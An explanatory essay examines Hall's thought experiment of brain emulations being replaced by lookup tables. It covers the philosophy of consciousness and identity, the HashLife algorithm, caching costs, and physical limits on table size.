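# Would emulated minds stay conscious, human and themselves if lookup tables replaced their interactions?

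## What is the thought experiment, and what does it ask?

Brain emulation means copying the workings of a particular person's brain into a computer, in enough detail that the resulting program remembers, decides and talks as that person would. The program is called an emulation, or "em" for short. Nobody has yet made one of a human being. In the Scientific American interview *When Simulations Replace Reality*, the economist Robin Hanson compared the method to moving an old program to a new machine. A programmer can watch the program run, guess how it works and write something similar, or can write an emulator, which makes the new machine behave like the old one, and run the old program without understanding it. Emulating a brain would require cheap computers, scans with fine enough spatial and chemical resolution, and a signal-processing model for every kind of brain cell. Hanson thought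 all three would probably be good enough within roughly a century.

An em made this way still has something that corresponds to each neuron. In a short blog post, *HashLife and Permutation City* (2016), the computer scientist J. Storrs Hall asked what would happen if engineers gradually removed that correspondence. By the end, a whole city of ems has become a very large list of stored results, and Hall closes by asking: "Are the ems still conscious? Human? Me?"

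### The dispute behind the post

Hall was responding to a dispute between two colleagues at George Mason University, Hanson and the economist Bryan Caplan. Hanson's *The Age of Em* forecasts a society in which ems do nearly all the work, and describes them in words ordinarily used for people. Caplan objected in a June 2016 review, *What's Wrong in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*. At the start of August, in *Is It Really Conscious?*, he argued that a machine could act as if it had feelings without having any. Hall's post followed on 6 August. In his summary, which he admits is oversimplified, Hanson counts an em as a person, so the happiness of a vast number of ems matters at least as much as that of the biological humans they outnumber, while Caplan thinks ems are just computer programs and cannot be happy.

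Hall thinks people's views on this depend mostly on their intuitions about what they are. His own intuition is close to Hanson's. As a lifelong AI researcher, he has always seen himself as a computational process that happens to run on an evolved biological brain. On that view, the same process running on something else would still be conscious, human and him. The thought experiment that follows therefore poses a difficulty for Hall's own view, and he doesn't say how he would answer it.

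### From neurons to a table

The thought experiment starts with an em that simulates a brain neuron by neuron. Hall then supposes that engineers begin to work out what various pieces of the brain do. Researchers have begun to do this for early processing in the retina and for several pathways in the visual and auditory cortex, and many of these pieces turn out to process data in ways that a programmer can write as an algorithm. Where nobody can write the algorithm, a neural network trained on recordings from real brains might imitate the piece closely enough. The engineers replace the piece's simulated neurons with either shortcut, and the rest of the em receives the same signals as before.

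They then repeat the replacement with a larger piece. Each time, less of the program corresponds to anything in the brain, but Hall stipulates that the em goes on acting exactly like the original person, with the same knowledge, memories, quirks and personality. This stipulation rules out the reply that an altered em would be a bit dull or strange, so anyone who thinks something is missing has to say what it is without pointing to the em's behaviour.

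If the process continues far enough, the whole mind becomes a single black box, a program whose only remaining connection with the person is that the same inputs lead to the same outputs. Hall then points to the conceptually simplest way to build the box, which is a lookup table that stores an answer for each possible question. The machine works nothing out when the question comes, so the box need not contain anything as intricate or mysterious as a brain. Every tenth of a second, the machine joins a large number that encodes everything arriving at the senses to a second that encodes the em's memory, and finds the line in the table for that pair. The line contains two more large numbers. One encodes all the nerve signals to the muscles, and the other is the new memory, which goes into the next lookup. The machine has no other mechanism, and a day of life takes 864,000 lookups.

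Suppose a friend asks such an em whether it wants coffee. The machine does a dozen or so lookups as the sound of the question comes in, and each one produces a slightly different memory number. When the friend stops talking, the machine looks up the current memory number together with the number for silence and an expectant face. It finds a line that holds the muscle signals for the beginning of "yes, please". The machine never compares coffee with tea. Hall remarks that John Searle must be smiling somewhere, referring to the philosopher who imagined a person with no knowledge of Chinese answering questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. Searle concluded that correct answers do not require understanding.

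Hall's table is a *state-carrying table* because it passes a memory from each step to the next. Much of the older discussion concerns a *history-indexed table*, whose key is everything said or sensed so far and whose entry is only the next output. Hal Finney's mailing-list message *Re: Implementation* (1999) describes one for conversation. The machine looks up the entire exchange so far, finds the reply and adds it to the record. Limiting conversations to 100 years keeps the table finite.

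### From one mind to a city

The last step extends the lookup table from single minds to the interactions between them. Hall takes it from HashLife, a method for speeding up the Game of Life (a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules) by storing what whole patches of the grid turn into several steps later. Hanson's forecast depends on strong economic pressure for efficiency, and Hall asks what the same pressure would do to ems whose owners could save computing time in this way. These "HashEms" would begin by skipping steps inside each mind. Then predictable interactions between several ems would go into the table as well. If two colleagues exchange the same pleasantries every morning, for example, the system could look up how the exchange leaves each of them without simulating the conversation. Ultimately the computer would skip all day-to-day interaction and recreation at the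 human level, and output only the behaviour of Em City as a whole towards whatever lies outside it.

Hall says he first heard the scheme from the roboticist Hans Moravec at a conference. In *Dualism Through Reductionism*, Moravec (1986) imagined a robot surgeon that replaces a conscious patient's brain with simulations, about 100 neurons at a time, and occasionally merges several simulations into one more efficient program. He held that the person would remain intact even if mathematical rewriting changed the program beyond recognition and skipped some of its operations.

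Hall's other reference is Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* (1994), in which scanned people live on as software. In one experiment, a computer computes the moments of such a person's life in scrambled order, and he doesn't notice. The novel's city runs on a cellular automaton, a grid of the same general kind as the Game of Life.

### Four places to put a table

Hall's story runs together several replacements that someone might reasonably judge differently. Four cases cover them.

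| Case | What the key describes | What the entry holds | What the computer still works out |
|---|---|---|---|
| A table for part of a mind | Signals entering that part, with any memory it keeps | Signals leaving it, with any new memory | The rest of the mind, and everything between minds |
| A table for a whole mind | One em's sensory input and its memory | Signals to the muscles and a new memory | The em's surroundings and its exchanges with others |
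| A table for dealings between minds | The ems involved, as they stand when an exchange begins | The same ems, as they stand when it is over | Whatever falls outside the exchange |
| A table for the whole city | What reaches Em City from outside, and the city's stored state | What leaves the city, and its new state | Nothing inside the city |

Hall specifies the format only for the whole mind. The last two rows apply the HashLife pattern to ems, as he seems to intend. The rows need not come in this order, because a table for interactions between minds could cover two ems that the computer otherwise simulates neuron by neuron.

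The cases differ in where behaviour has to match. If a table replaces part of a mind, it must send the right signals to the neighbouring parts. If it replaces a whole mind, the em must still say and do the right things, and a friend actually hears it say "yes, please". If it replaces the interactions between minds, the ems never exchange any words, although both carry on as if they had. If it replaces the whole city, only the city's exports have to be right, and no line in the table need belong to any particular em. Someone could accept a table for a whole mind but reject one for interactions, arguing that a conversation nobody had was not part of anybody's life.

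Most of the existing argument is about replacing a whole mind with a lookup table. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, examines the best-known version, a program that can convince a judge it is human by looking up what to say next in any conversation. The literature on that case is relevant to Em City, but it can't settle the cases in which individual behaviour has disappeared too.

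### What "conscious" means here, and what functionalists hold

Philosophers say that a creature or system has *phenomenal consciousness*, or experience, when there is something it is like to be that creature or system. Caplan gives felt happiness as an example. He can tell that he is happy even with his eyes shut, but when he looks at other people he sees smiling faces and never the happiness. Reports of feelings are different from experience, since a diary may be full of them and no one supposes that the diary feels anything. Hall's first question has to be about experience, because he has already stipulated that the ems behave just as the originals would, which includes talking about their feelings.

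*Functionalism* is the view that a state is mental because of its causal role, not the material it consists of. For a functionalist, pain is whatever state injury causes and which then produces wincing, complaint and a wish for it to stop. To judge lookup tables, a functionalist has to choose between two versions of the view. Suppose two children both answer "fifty-six" when a teacher asks for seven times eight. One has memorised the multiplication table, and the other adds up seven eights. If they would give the same answers to every question the teacher could ask, *input-output functionalism* implies that there is no mental difference that matters between them, because it holds that matching inputs and outputs is enough for a mind. *Causal-organisation functionalism* also requires the inner states to affect one another in the right pattern. The children differ in this respect, since only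 the second goes through a series of running totals, each leading to the next.

The match has to cover possible questions as well as actual ones. A recording of a child saying "fifty-six", played at the right moment, answers the question the teacher asked but would have been wrong for almost any other. A *counterfactual* is a truth about what a system would have done if its input had been different. A complete lookup table gets the counterfactuals right and the recording doesn't, so an input-output functionalist can dismiss the recording but has to accept the table.

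Finney's message illustrates what worries causal-organisation functionalists. His conversation table stores replies, but not the emotional state behind a reply or the answers the speaker considered and rejected, and a secret that someone keeps for life would never appear in a reply. An input-output functionalist thinks such things matter only if they could show up in something the person might say or do, while a causal-organisation functionalist thinks they must be present in any case. Hall's state-carrying table comes somewhat closer to meeting that requirement than Finney's, since its memory number could include a record of the rejected answers, though a record of having weighed two answers is not obviously the same as weighing them.

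*Multiple realisability* is the claim that the same mental state can exist in different physical materials. Chess is a common comparison, since people can play the same game with carved wood, bottle caps or shapes on a screen. In *Simulation, Consciousness, Existence*, Moravec (1998) applies the idea to a simulated person, whose world would have the same internal relationships whether the computer stored its data as charges on chips, marks on a tape or pulses in a delay line. Hall relies on multiple realisability when he says that running the same computation on another substrate would make no difference to him.

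It supports his starting point, but little of what comes after. Replacing neurons with chips changes the material but keeps the pattern of causes, as playing chess with bottle caps keeps the moves of the game, whereas replacing a simulated brain with a table changes the pattern. If two chess players are so predictable that a friend can look up the result of their next game instead, the game doesn't take place, which is different from playing it with other pieces. So a person can firmly believe in multiple realisability and be happy to become a neuron-by-neuron em without yet having a view about the table.

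### Three separate questions

Hall says the neuron-by-neuron em would be conscious, human and him. By the end of the post he asks about each separately, which is right because the answers can differ. *What's Wrong in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em* quotes a passage in which Hanson also lists "is it conscious?" and "Is it me?" among the questions people usually raise about ems, before putting both aside.

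Ordinary cases show that being conscious and being human are different. Caplan and most other people are virtually sure that a mouse is conscious, and it isn't human. A patient in a deep coma is human and may have no experience. "Human" is also ambiguous, unlike "conscious" in the sense above. It can mean belonging to a biological species, which no em does, or having a human kind of mind and life, which an em might have. Hanson and Caplan even use the word "descendants" differently, since Hanson includes ems and Caplan means biological humans.

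The third question is about identity. It is a separate question because someone can be conscious and human without being you, as your neighbour is. Moravec describes people who apply this distinction to uploading. They agree that the copying would work as advertised, and that the copy might have a great time exploring the universe under their name. But they say the copy would be a new person, and that if the procedure destroyed the original, it would have killed them. Moravec thinks they are mistaken, because in his view a person is a pattern and goes wherever that pattern goes. Their position is still consistent, so establishing that a copy is conscious would not settle whether it is the same person as the original.

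Even if the em is the same person, that doesn't settle whether it is conscious or human. Many philosophers tie personal identity to *psychological continuity*, meaning overlapping chains of memory, intention, belief and character that link a person at one time to a person at another. Hall's table passes on a memory number every tenth of a second and by stipulation preserves the person's character. It might therefore satisfy some versions of that condition even if the em had no conscious experience, unless one adds that only something capable of experience can be a person. Being the same person might not require staying human either. Moravec expects uploaded minds to take in the memories of other people and eventually of other species, and a series of changes, each small enough to count as survival, could turn you into such a mind.

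The three questions are also clearer in some of the four cases than in others. When a table replaces part of a mind, "me" plainly refers to a person with a few replaced parts, but when a table replaces the whole city, it is unclear which part of the system the word refers to. Anyone comparing the em with the person who was scanned would have to settle that first.

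## How can a lookup table replace a computation?

The factorial of 5 is 120, whether someone multiplies 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 or reads the answer off a printed list. In mathematics a function is only the pairing of questions with answers, not the procedure or the list that supplies them. The AI researcher Donald Michie based a programming technique on this truism in *"Memo" Functions and Machine Learning* (1968). According to a summary of the same title (Popplestone 1998), Michie gave every function a "rule part", which works answers out, and a "rote part", which is a lookup table. The machine uses whichever is more convenient, and whenever it uses the rule it adds the answer to the table. Programmers now call this memoisation, or caching.

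Storing results can avoid a lot of work even on a small problem. Acar, Blelloch and Harper (2011), in *Selective Memoization*, use the Fibonacci numbers as an example, where each number is the sum of the two before it. A program that simply applies this definition recalculates the early numbers repeatedly and needs about 2.7 million function calls to reach the thirtieth. If it stores each number when it first finds it, it calculates only 31. Acar and colleagues also proved that programs in the language they designed return the same results with caching as without. Hall's HashEms borrow from a method that also gives the same results with caching, and that can jump over stretches of time.

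### HashLife

John Conway's Game of Life runs on an unlimited grid of square cells, each either on or off. An on cell stays on if two or three of its eight neighbours are on, and otherwise turns off. An off cell turns on if exactly three of its neighbours are on. All cells update at the same time. The obvious program applies these rules to every cell at every step. Bill Gosper noticed that large Life patterns often repeat themselves in different places and at different times, and described a way to take advantage of this in *Exploiting Regularities in Large Cellular Spaces* (1984).

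HashLife divides the grid into square blocks. A block of side 2<sup>n</sup> consists of four quadrants of side 2<sup>n−1</sup>, which are divided in the same way down to single cells. The computer stores each block as four pointers, one to each quadrant, and reuses an existing block if it has the same four quadrants. An empty universe 2<sup>32</sup> cells wide contains about 18 quintillion cells, but HashLife needs only 33 blocks to represent it, one for each size, because the four quadrants of an empty block are all the same smaller empty block. Changing a single cell in any universe of that width, however crowded, takes at most 33 new blocks.

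That saves space. To save time, each block also has room for a fifth pointer, to what Gosper calls its RESULT. For a block 2<sup>n</sup> cells wide, the RESULT is the central square, half as wide, as it will be 2<sup>n−2</sup> steps later. The RESULT of a 4 × 4 block is its central 2 × 2 square one step later, that of an 8 × 8 block is its central 4 × 4 square two steps later, and that of a 256 × 256 block is its central 128 × 128 square 64 steps later.

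The result covers only the centre because it is computed without the block's surroundings. A cell's next state depends only on itself and its immediate neighbours, so influence travels at most one cell per step. In an 8 × 8 block, the central square has a border two cells wide, and the jump is two steps long. Cells just outside the block can alter the border's outer ring after one step and its inner ring after two, but they cannot affect the central square before the jump ends. For larger blocks, the border and the jump grow together. The stored result therefore exactly matches step-by-step simulation wherever the block appears.

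The computer finds a missing RESULT by combining thirteen smaller ones. Ben Lynn's tutorial *Get a Life* works through the 8 × 8 case on a chessboard. Nine overlapping 4 × 4 blocks cover the board. Each determines its central 2 × 2 square one step later, and these nine squares form the board's central 6 × 6 area at step one. Four overlapping 4 × 4 blocks cover that area, and their results form the central 4 × 4 square at step two. For a bigger block, nine half-width blocks cover the first half of the jump and four cover the second. If any of the thirteen results is missing, the computer finds it the same way, until it gets down to 4 × 4 blocks and applies the Life rule directly.

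Without stored results, this method would take more work than ordinary simulation, because a block 256 cells wide would require 13<sup>6</sup>, or about 4.8 million, separate 4 × 4 calculations. With a table, most of the thirteen smaller results needed at each step are usually already stored. Rokicki (2006), in *An Algorithm for Compressing Space and Time*, ran a pattern called the breeder for a trillion generations and printed its final population, about 1.3 sextillion cells, in less than a second. The breeder's population grows with the square of the number of generations. The program starts out slower than a conventional one, because it has to build and search its table, but speeds up sharply as the table fills. LifeWiki's *HashLife* page reports that HashLife also ran a Life pattern that works as a computer (a Turing machine) to its six-octillionth generation in under 30 seconds.

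These figures come from patterns that repeat themselves. In lecture slides on the algorithm, *HashLife*, Erickson (2024) suggests that the running time is roughly proportional to the "amount of novelty" in the stretch of time the program covers, and asks whether anyone can make that intuition precise. Some repetition doesn't save time, because a pattern that recurs a few cells to the left may straddle the block boundaries differently, and the computer then treats it as new. *Visualizing computation in large-scale cellular automata* (2021) suggests that regularities that allow such a speed-up may indicate that a system generates little that is new. If that is right, very little new could happen in a city of ems that HashLife could accelerate a trillionfold.

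### Time without a common clock

A computer running HashLife advances parts of the grid separately rather than all together. Gosper considered displaying each result as the computer obtained it, and found the picture incomprehensible. Time ran at different speeds in different places, and in some places it seemed to run backwards, since the thirteen smaller calculations overlap and repeat some events. A travelling pattern might vanish and later reappear in several places at once. John Regehr points out in the blog post *Does a Simulation Really Need to Be Run?* that two cells *n* cells apart can be up to *n* steps apart in time. The post takes its example of minds inside HashLife from Moravec's book *Mind Children*.

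The order of calculation can reverse the order of simulated events. Suppose the computer has taken an eastern region to step 1,000, where an arrangement of cells appears for the first time. It then turns to a western region that is still at step 200 and finds the same arrangement. It uses the stored result, although the eastern case is 800 steps later in simulated time. Gosper noticed the irony that an "old" block may belong to a later simulated time than the "new" one it stands in for. What an arrangement leads to depends only on the arrangement, so nothing has travelled backwards within the simulated world. In Em City, though, the only calculation of what happened in one office on Monday might be one that the computer did for a different office's Thursday.

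The moments that HashLife skips can be recovered. Gosper wrote a second procedure that displays any part of the grid at any step by following the pointers down to the relevant blocks and calculating whatever is missing. A bare list of inputs and outputs doesn't allow this. Someone with Hall's table for a whole mind could read the em's state at each tenth of a second, but would need the emulator that filled the table to recover what happened in between.

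### Filling the table

Programmers can fill a lookup table beforehand or have the program add entries as cases arise. Erickson's version of HashLife does both. It works out the results for all 65,536 possible 4 × 4 blocks in advance. For larger blocks, it stores only the cases it encounters, because even at 8 × 8 there are 2<sup>64</sup> possible blocks, about 18 quintillion.

Natal and Al-saadi (2024), in *Fast Simulation of Cellular Automata by Self-Composition*, tried the first approach on Rule 30, a single row of cells with chaotic behaviour, for which they say Gosper's method performs poorly. Their table gives a cell's state several steps later for every possible neighbourhood. Each extra step skipped adds one cell to either side of the key, which multiplies the number of entries by four. A table that skips 27 steps has a 55-cell key and takes up 4.5 petabytes. They estimate that it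 would overtake a well-optimised ordinary program after about 60 years of running. The lookups would be exact despite the chaotic behaviour, but the table needs so many entries that it is hardly worth having.

Some systems allow a shortcut that needs no table. *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) gives the example of Rule 102, in which each cell's next state is the sum of itself and its right-hand neighbour, counting 1 + 1 as 0. After any number of steps that is a power of two, a cell is the sum of its original state and that of the cell that many places to the right, because the contributions of the cells in between cancel out. Computing one cell's state after 1,024 steps takes 524,800 cell updates by simulation, but the formula takes one addition once the program has found the two cells. Hall's engineers hope for this kind of shortcut when they replace simulated neurons in the retina with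 an algorithm. His story ends with a table because nobody expects a formula for a whole personality.

His story needs both ways of filling a table. The table for a whole mind has no mechanism except lookup, so it must already contain every case that could come up, including those that never will. HashEms, like HashLife, store results as they go, so every entry in their table records something the emulator once computed in full. They must also keep a complete emulator, because the next case may be new. In a city run this way, some thinking would still be computed in the ordinary way whenever something surprising happened.

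### What the key records

Neuroscientists already use small versions of both history-indexed and state-carrying tables. Pham, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Hierarchies in Multi-Scale Models of Neural Systems*, replaced detailed models of synapses, the junctions between neurons, with a history-indexed table. The strength of a synapse's response depends on how recently earlier pulses arrived. For one type of receptor, the key is the times since the last four pulses within a one-second window, rounded to the nearest 5 milliseconds. That gives 64,684,950 entries, which a cluster of 1,000 processor cores took about five hours to fill. The table-based synapses ran up to 56 times faster than the detailed ones.

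Naveros, Garrido and colleagues (2017), in *Event- and Time-Driven Techniques*, describe state-carrying tables for whole neurons. The computer looks up a neuron's previous state and the time since its last update, and finds its new state. It can therefore leave the neuron alone until a signal arrives, then bring it up to date in one step. The voltage table has four dimensions for their simplest neuron and seven for the more realistic Hodgkin-Huxley neuron. With 20 values along each dimension, those tables would have 160,000 and 1.28 billion entries.

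For a deterministic system, a state-carrying table and a history-indexed table can produce the same behaviour. If you know how an em started and everything that has reached its senses since, you can in principle work out its present state, so a complete history can replace a memory. But the history grows with every tick, while a memory number can stay the same length. A state-carrying table can also use one entry for many pasts if they left the em in the same state. A history-indexed table has to list each past separately, or else cut the history short, as Pham and colleagues did.

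How much a state-carrying table leaves out depends on what its memory number encodes. Suppose it encodes the full state of the simulated brain, every voltage and every synapse. A simulation with the tenth-of-a-millisecond steps that Pham and colleagues used passes through 1,000 states in each of Hall's tenths of a second. The table goes directly from the first to the last, omitting only the processing in between. The em is still in the right brain state ten times a second, and each of those states still determines the next, given the input. Seen this way, Hall's table is a simulation with an unusually long time step, and ordinary simulations also leave out whatever happens within their own steps.

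Hall says only that the number "represents your memory", so it could hold much less. A table that only has to get the behaviour right can give two brain states the same number if they would lead to the same behaviour whatever happened to the em afterwards. The number also need not have parts that correspond to parts of a brain. It could be a serial number, like the labels Lynn's program gives to blocks. In HashLife, though, the computer can follow a label down through the quadrants to the individual cells, while a serial number for an em's memory might lead only to the next line of the table. Two tables that fit Hall's description could therefore differ greatly in how much of the brain's organisation they preserve.

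Some neuron simulation software already uses lookup tables. According to *Beyond LIF Neurons on Neuromorphic Hardware*, the widely used NEURON simulator reads the properties of ion channels (the pores that carry electric current through a neuron's membrane) from a table with entries one millivolt apart, and interpolates between them. A neuron-by-neuron em built with such software would contain lookup tables from the beginning, though few people would think of objecting to tables at this small scale.

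### How much caching saves

Let a full computation cost 1 unit, and suppose a lookup costs a thousandth of that. If the computer finds 99% of cases in the table, the average cost per case is

0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01099,

which makes the cached system about 91 times cheaper. (Charging for the failed lookups as well raises the cost to 0.011 and hardly changes the answer.) The share of cases in the table matters far more than the speed of the lookup:

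| Share of cases found | Average cost | Times cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5005 | 2 |
| 90% | 0.1009 | 10 |
| 99% | 0.01099 | 91 |
| 99.9% | 0.001999 | 500 |

Even if lookups took no computation, a 99% success rate could reduce the system's computation by at most a factor of 100, because the computer would still have to work out one case in every hundred. A larger reduction would require finding more matches.

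The calculation makes two generous assumptions: that lookups are fast and that the table already exists. Acar and colleagues warn that checking whether two large inputs are equal can take so long that caching stops being worthwhile, and a key that describes a whole brain would be a very large input. HashLife avoids this problem by storing each distinct block only once, so the computer can compare two blocks by comparing their addresses. As for building the table, Sunehag distinguishes the work that stored information saves from the work of producing it. A chess program's table of endgames, for example, is quick to consult but laborious to build. Storing a case that never comes up again saves no work, but still requires a full computation and space to keep the result.

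### Two ems say good morning

Suppose two ems, Ada and Ben, work in the same office and wish each other good morning every day. To skip simulating the exchange, the computer needs a table entry whose key describes both of them before it and whose result describes both of them after it. If Ada has slept badly, or Ben has heard that she is about to get the job he wanted, that could change a tone of voice and then what each of them remembers later. The key in an exact table must therefore include everything in both minds that could affect the outcome.

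The key must also cover anything that reaches them while they are talking. In HashLife, the border keeps outside influences from affecting the result, because nothing in Life can cross it in time. Em City has no comparable speed limit, so a call from the far side of the city can reach Ada halfway through the word "morning". The engineers would have to hold her calls until the greeting was over or add whatever arrived to the key.

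If the key includes both complete minds, the computer would practically never find a match for this pair. On Tuesday Ada and Ben remember Monday's greeting, so even if their routine doesn't change, neither is in the same state as on Monday. Copies are an exception. Because an em is software, someone could start two pairs from the same saved files and give them identical inputs. The second pair could then reuse the first pair's results until their inputs differed. That might be quite valuable to an employer with thousands of identical workers, but it is not what Hall means by predictable interactions.

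One remedy is to leave out of the key any information that doesn't affect the result. Acar and colleagues illustrate this with a function of three numbers that checks whether the first is positive and, if it is, uses only the second. The answer stored for 7, 11 and 20 is then also exactly right for 4, 11 and 50, because the first number is positive in both cases and the third isn't used. Similarly, if Ada's memory of a childhood holiday has no effect on the greeting, the key can leave it out. The entry then has to list changes to make to Ada instead of storing a complete new Ada, because she still has the memory and the key doesn't include it.

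This works when someone can show that the omitted part has no effect, which is easy for a three-line function but hard for a brain. A neuron-by-neuron emulation updates every neuron at every step, so a record of everything it used to produce "good morning" might include nearly all of Ada's emulated brain. Most of those influences are presumably tiny, but ignoring them for that reason may make the answer slightly wrong. Saving a lot of computation on conversations would almost certainly require accepting that risk.

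Engineers have well-tested methods for approximate matching. Ansys' *In-Situ Adaptive Tabulation (ISAT)* documentation describes one for simulating chemical reactions. The program looks for a stored mixture close to the present one. If the present mixture is within a set margin of error, the program interpolates from the stored result. Otherwise, it does the full calculation and can add a new entry to the table. Human memory also retrieves things by resemblance. An Ada-and-Ben table built this way would find the most similar greeting on record and adjust it slightly. Ideally, a day when Ben had just been bereaved would fall outside the margin and require the full calculation.

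The margin is hard to choose because nobody has a measure of how different a remembered conversation may be before it is the wrong one, whereas a chemist can state an acceptable error in temperature or concentration. Errors can also carry over, because what Ada remembers of a slightly wrong greeting becomes part of the key for her next exchange. Minds may damp out small errors like this, as people mostly do with a misheard word, but some may grow. At the smallest scale, the output of the synapse tables of Pham and colleagues differed from that of the detailed models by roughly 6 to 12%. In a simulated neuron with both types of receptor, signal timing drifted further from the original as pulses came faster, probably because more of the relevant history fell outside the key.

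Hall stipulates that the em goes on acting just like the original person, and supposes that economic pressure drives the replacement. These assumptions conflict when the table replaces dealings between minds. An exact table is faithful but rarely finds a match, while a table that finds plenty of matches will sometimes give Ada and Ben a different morning from the one they would have had. Most of the philosophical questions are about what would follow if the match were perfect. But the HashEms an employer would pay for would be approximations, and somebody would have to decide how good they needed to be.

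### Chance

Gosper wrote his algorithm for deterministic systems, in which the same arrangement always leads to the same result, so the computer can store just one result per block. If an emulation includes random events, such as whether a synapse releases its chemical signal, Ada and Ben might start in the same states but part on good terms one time and on slightly worse terms another.

Computers usually generate random numbers with a formula that starts from a number called a seed. Sunehag notes that fixing a language model's seed, along with the rest of its state and its inputs, makes the whole run deterministic. The engineers can therefore keep the table exact by adding the seed to the key. A commenter on Regehr's post makes the point more generally, treating a random simulation as a large family of deterministic ones. If the random numbers come from a physical source with no seed, the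 engineers can record the numbers and add those to the key instead. Both methods make the key longer, so matches become even rarer.

The table could instead store several possible outcomes with their probabilities and draw one at each lookup. This preserves how often each outcome occurs, but not which one would have occurred on a particular morning. Each stored outcome also has to cover both ems together, or Ada might remember a joke that Ben doesn't remember telling. The policy that needs the fewest resources is to keep whichever result came up first and reuse it every time. Every matching morning would then go exactly as the first one did, so Ben would always or never give a reply that he would otherwise have given one time in three.

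## How large would the table be, and could one be built?

A table that works without an emulator has to contain every case in advance. A key of *k* bits can take 2<sup>k</sup> values, so the table needs 2<sup>k</sup> rows, and each added bit doubles that number. A line of only fifty typed characters, at the usual eight bits each, makes a 400-bit key, which needs about 10<sup>120</sup> rows.

Suppose the memory number in Hall's key takes a billion bits, or 125 megabytes, which seems modest for a lifetime. The table would then need about 10<sup>300,000,000</sup> rows. Writing that number out in full, at 3,000 digits a page, would fill 100,000 pages. Adding a million bits for a tenth of a second of sight and sound would raise the exponent by only about 0.1%.

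Even if the table left out the billion-bit numbers that don't encode any memory the em could have, which may be most of them, it would still need at least 10<sup>120</sup> rows, however cleverly the engineers encoded the memory. With a free afternoon and some patience, a person can memorize a 120-digit number. There are 10<sup>120</sup> such numbers, and the em must be able to recite whichever one it was given, so its memory number has to be different in each case. Each memory number needs at least one row. An ordinary computer can store the same 120 digits in about 400 bits, because it only needs room for the number the em actually learned, while the table needs a row for every number the em might have learned.

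### What the universe can hold

In *Computational Capacity of the Universe*, the physicist Seth Lloyd (2002) estimated how much computing all the matter within our cosmic horizon could have done since the big bang. A system's energy limits how many elementary operations it can perform per second, which gives a total of about 10<sup>120</sup> operations so far. The number of distinct states it can be in limits how much it can store. That limit is about 10<sup>90</sup> bits for matter and radiation, counting every degree of freedom of every particle, and about 10<sup>120</sup> bits if gravity can store information too.

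At one bit per row, a table with a 300-bit key would use up all the matter. A 400-bit key would use up the gravitational storage as well. Filling a row takes at least one operation, so filling that table would also take all the operations the universe has had time for. Omohundro (2014), in *The Whole Universe Can't Search 500 Bits*, uses slightly higher figures from Lloyd's later work, 10<sup>92</sup> bits and 10<sup>122</sup> operations, but they make almost no difference. Extra universes wouldn't help with the billion-bit memory either. If each held 10<sup>120</sup> of its rows, the number of universes needed would still be 10 to the power of about 300 million.

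Complete tables can exist for very small parts of a mind. Lloyd put the storage of all the world's computers in 2002 at about 10<sup>21</sup> bits, which he considered an overestimate. That could hold a table with a 70-bit key and one bit per row, and a thousandfold increase in storage would add only ten bits to the key. The Hodgkin-Huxley neuron table described earlier, with 1.28 billion entries, has a key of about 30 bits. One table covering three such neurons at the same resolution would need more than 10<sup>24</sup> entries. So engineers could tabulate neurons one by one, but not a whole brain region, unless the region's memory and the signals it exchanged with its neighbours were very simple.

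### How long could a table keep talking?

Most published estimates concern typed conversation, which carries far less information than a body's senses. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *GAZP vs. GLUT* (2008) considers conversations of twenty remarks, ten words each, in Basic English, which has 850 words. That makes 200 words in all, with 850 choices for each:

850<sup>200</sup> = 10<sup>200 × 2.9294</sup> ≈ 7.6 × 10<sup>585</sup>.

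This is more than a table needs. McDermott points out that the key can leave out the machine's own remarks, because the other speaker's remarks already determine them. If half the remarks are the machine's, that leaves 850<sup>100</sup> keys, or about 9 × 10<sup>292</sup>. Most of these are nonsense, but the table still needs them, because a judge may type nonsense and a person would have some reply to it.

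Longer conversations produce much larger numbers. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block considers an hour-long test with 100 sentences. He assumes, in his words "utterly arbitrarily", that there are 10<sup>15</sup> meaningful twenty-word sentences, which gives 10<sup>1500</sup> conversations. McDermott allows a vocabulary of 10,000 words, a few invented ones and up to 85 words a turn, and calculates that a judge could type 3.3 × 10<sup>367</sup> different things in a single turn. Over fifty turns, the total exceeds 10<sup>17,000</sup>. The estimates are thousands of orders of magnitude apart, but even the smallest far exceeds Lloyd's limits.

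The computer scientist Stuart Shieber calculated how long a conversation the largest possible table could keep up. In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, Shieber (2007) concluded that it would be less than a minute. Shieber (2014) refined the calculation in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*. He assumes that people speak 200 words a minute and that each word carries five bits of information, since English is fairly predictable. Conversation then supplies about 16.7 bits a second, so after *t* seconds there are 2<sup>16.7*t*</sup> possible histories, and the machine needs a stored reply for each. For storage he allows one bit in every cube about 10<sup>−35</sup> metres across (the Planck length), which he calls a gross overestimate. A store the size of the observable universe would then hold about 2<sup>610</sup> bits, enough for about 36.6 seconds of conversation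 (610 divided by 16.7).

A machine that size would take billions of years to fetch a reply from its far edge. Shieber therefore added the condition that a signal must be able to travel from the centre to the edge and back before the test ends. The radius that allows the longest conversation is then 13.5 light-seconds, or about 4 million kilometres. The round trip takes 26.9 seconds, and the machine holds just enough replies for a conversation of that length. A smaller machine would run out of replies sooner, and a larger one couldn't fetch replies from its outermost parts before the test ended. The result no longer depends on the size or age of the universe.

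| What the calculation assumes | Longest conversation |
|---|---|
| A store as large as the observable universe, with no delay in fetching replies | 36.6 seconds |
| The same, in a universe ten times older | 37.2 seconds |
| One round trip to the edge of the store at the speed of light | 26.9 seconds |
| The same, with capacity limited by the store's surface area | 18.0 seconds |
| A store one mile in radius, with a terabit in each cubic centimetre | 5.6 seconds |

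The second row shows how little the physical details matter. A universe ten times older would have a thousand times the volume, but this would let the table cover only ten more bits of conversation, or 0.6 seconds. The fourth row uses a result from quantum gravity that the information a region can hold depends on its surface area rather than its volume. Shieber also noted in the 2007 paper that even if his estimate of the universe's capacity were too low by a thousand orders of magnitude, the table would still run out of room within five minutes of conversation.

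Block suggests that the table might be smaller if the machine used Basic English, misread sentences, got bored and rambled, as real people do, though he concedes that such tricks only postpone the table's explosive growth. McDermott objects that a program with enough of these tricks would no longer be an exhaustive table. Anyone who called it mindless would need a new argument, because the usual one depends on the machine only looking things up.

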